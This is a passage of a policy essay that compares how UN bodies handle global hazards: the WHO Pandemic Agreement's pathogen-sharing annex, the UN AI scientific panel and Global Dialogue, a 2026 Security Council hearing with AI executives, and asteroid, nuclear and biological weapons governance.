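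In the committee vote the day before the WHO Pandemic Agreement was adopted, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained, including Italy, Poland, Israel, Iran and Russia. The United States had already announced that it was leaving WHO and did not take part. Its absence left the agreement without WHO's largest donor and the home of several leading vaccine makers.

The most important exchange is not yet final. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen are supposed to share samples and genetic sequences quickly. In return, participating companies would set aside 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic for WHO to distribute, at least half of it free.

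An earlier dispute shows why poorer countries want this guarantee. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because companies abroad could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a similar exchange for pandemic influenza, and several manufacturers have since signed contracts to supply part of their output, so such an exchange can be agreed for at least one virus and a few companies.

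Members left the detailed rules to a separate annex, which they planned to adopt in May 2026. They missed that date, and governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex exists, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

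The main dispute is over who must sign a contract. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries would then have to share their data without a guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines, since WHO could not hold an unknown user to a promise. But open access can speed up vaccine development. In January 2020, scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus, and companies abroad began designing vaccines within days without signing a contract.

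In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that in September negotiators were also still discussing how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases to use, and how to supervise the system. He writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and describes the talks as calm. Some delegates told him they saw no reason to rush because so much depended on the details. If the negotiations finish in May 2027, they will have taken almost five and a half years, more than five times as long as it took to develop the first COVID-19 vaccines.

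### Advanced AI

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military uses of AI. Finlay (2026), who co-led one of the Dialogue's sessions, explains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the panel is supposed to provide evidence and the Dialogue is supposed to turn it into direction for policymakers.

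The panel has 40 members from every region, who serve for three years and do not represent governments or companies. The Assembly created it without a vote, but by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the members, the United States had come to oppose it. As with the nuclear war panel, the appointments needed only a majority, and they passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

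The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than a year after the Assembly created it, and plans a fuller one for 2027. The panel's central difficulty is that governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, they may be unable to prevent the harm. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

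The report also explains why most governments have little influence over AI. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so an independent panel could be valuable to them even if it never leads to a rule.

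Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Assembly had designed the meeting to produce a co-chairs' summary rather than an agreement, so the outcome could not bind anyone. The next Dialogue takes place in New York in 2027.

The Security Council could in principle make binding rules on AI. It first met on the subject in 2023 and again in 2024. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Bengio. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Amodei described badly managed AI as a possible "risk to humanity as a whole". His requests included agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet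 Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026).

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Sound The Alarm On AI Risks At UN* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within months, so their leaders had reason to appear responsible. Common standards might also suit large companies that can afford to meet them. But verification and incident reporting would expose the companies' own failures, and both had had serious ones that summer. Bengio was less willing to accept their account of the competition. He told the Council that the race resulted from companies' choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

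The United States and China disagreed sharply. White House adviser Michael Kratsios wanted each government to develop its own expertise and institutions, and to cooperate internationally only by sharing good practice. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and international cooperation.

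China's position may be sincere, but China has not yet had to give anything up for it. International limits would constrain the leading country most, and Beijing can support them knowing that the United States will probably block them. Accepting foreign inspectors in its data centres would be a better test of China's sincerity. The United States has a veto, so unless its position changes, the Council can hear warnings about AI but cannot require anyone to act on them.

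### Whether the venue or the hazard explains the results

All five hazards have a UN body or a treaty open to nearly every state, but the results range from a working warning system to a weapons ban with no compliance checks. Universal membership alone therefore cannot explain success or failure.

The hazards differ in ways that fit the results better. No government gains from an asteroid strike, and defending against one does not usually weaken any country's army or economy. A few space agencies can do most of the work. Astronomers can also measure the danger, so governments could agree in advance on the probability that would trigger a warning. The planning group can work by unanimous decision, the same rule that prevented agreement at the NPT conference, because its members rarely have a reason to object.

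Asteroid defence might lose these advantages in a serious emergency. If a large asteroid appeared with little warning, a nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect it. A 1963 treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in space, and other governments might not trust the state that launched the device. The planning group has been collecting research on this option, but its members would probably find it much harder to agree unanimously if they had to recommend using it.

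Nuclear and biological weapons are harder to govern because some governments believe they gain from having them, or fear that a rival would cheat. Agreements among a few countries have run into the same obstacle. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological facilities, but they fell out over access and the visits ended within a few years. The United States and Russia also let New START lapse without a successor. These failures outside the United Nations suggest that the venue is not the main problem.

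Small groups have done better where they needed only their own members' cooperation. The Australia Group, now about 40 countries, began in 1985 by coordinating export controls on ingredients for chemical weapons. In the early 1990s it added dangerous pathogens and the equipment for growing them. Its members can refuse to sell without the buyer's consent. But the group does not stop a member from misusing what it already has, and some developing countries resent controls they had no part in writing.

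The two nuclear cases show that procedure still matters. The hazard was the same and nearly all the same governments took part, but a majority could create the scientific panel, while one objection could block the NPT document. The AI panel followed the same pattern as the nuclear one. UN bodies can therefore produce assessments over the opposition of powerful states when a majority is enough, but they have much more difficulty getting those states to accept limits.

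Finlay's comparison with aviation fits this explanation. She points out that states founded the International Civil Aviation Organization in 1944 and that common rules helped make flying very safe. But every country with an airport benefits when foreign aircraft follow the same rules, and airlines gain little from crashes. A country that believes it is winning a race in AI may expect to lose by following common rules, even if those rules would make everyone safer.

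These five cases cannot settle the question because they differ in age, funding and timing as well as in hazard, and the most successful case was also the easiest. States also negotiated the inspection system for chemical weapons just after the Cold War, when relations between the great powers were unusually good. Negotiators might have secured inspections for biological weapons too if they had finished then.

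### What would settle the matter

The Pandemic Agreement is the fairest test of the UN now under way. Nobody wants a pandemic or an asteroid impact, but preparing for a pandemic requires governments and companies to give up something valuable. It would be a start if members adopted an annex in May 2027. The evidence for the UN would be stronger if 60 states, including most of the large vaccine producers outside the United States, ratified the agreement and the exchange of samples for doses then worked in an outbreak. The affected country would have to share samples within days, and manufacturers would have to deliver doses to WHO while their own governments still wanted them.

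If the annex fails, a smaller group, such as the European Union, Japan, Brazil and the African Union, might still agree on a similar exchange and keep to it. That would suggest that the obstacle had been the need to satisfy nearly every government. If no group could agree on terms, the conflict over vaccines and data would be the better explanation, and moving the talks elsewhere would not have helped.

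For AI, the outcome to look for is a binding duty that both the United States and China accept and that a third party can verify. For example, companies might have to report within 72 hours any AI system that escaped their control, and outside inspectors might be able to examine the records. If such a duty came out of the Global Dialogue, it would be strong evidence in the UN's favor, because both the hazard and the rivalry make agreement hard. If it came from talks between Washington and Beijing while the Dialogue produced only summaries, supporters of small groups would have the better case. If the two countries agreed on it first and the General Assembly then opened it to all states, AI would have followed the same path as the NPT.

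No agreement in any venue would be the hardest result to interpret. It could mean that rivalry over AI is too strong for any venue, or only that governments had too little time. The panel's full report and the next Dialogue are both due in 2027, and AI companies will probably release several generations of models before governments have responded to either.
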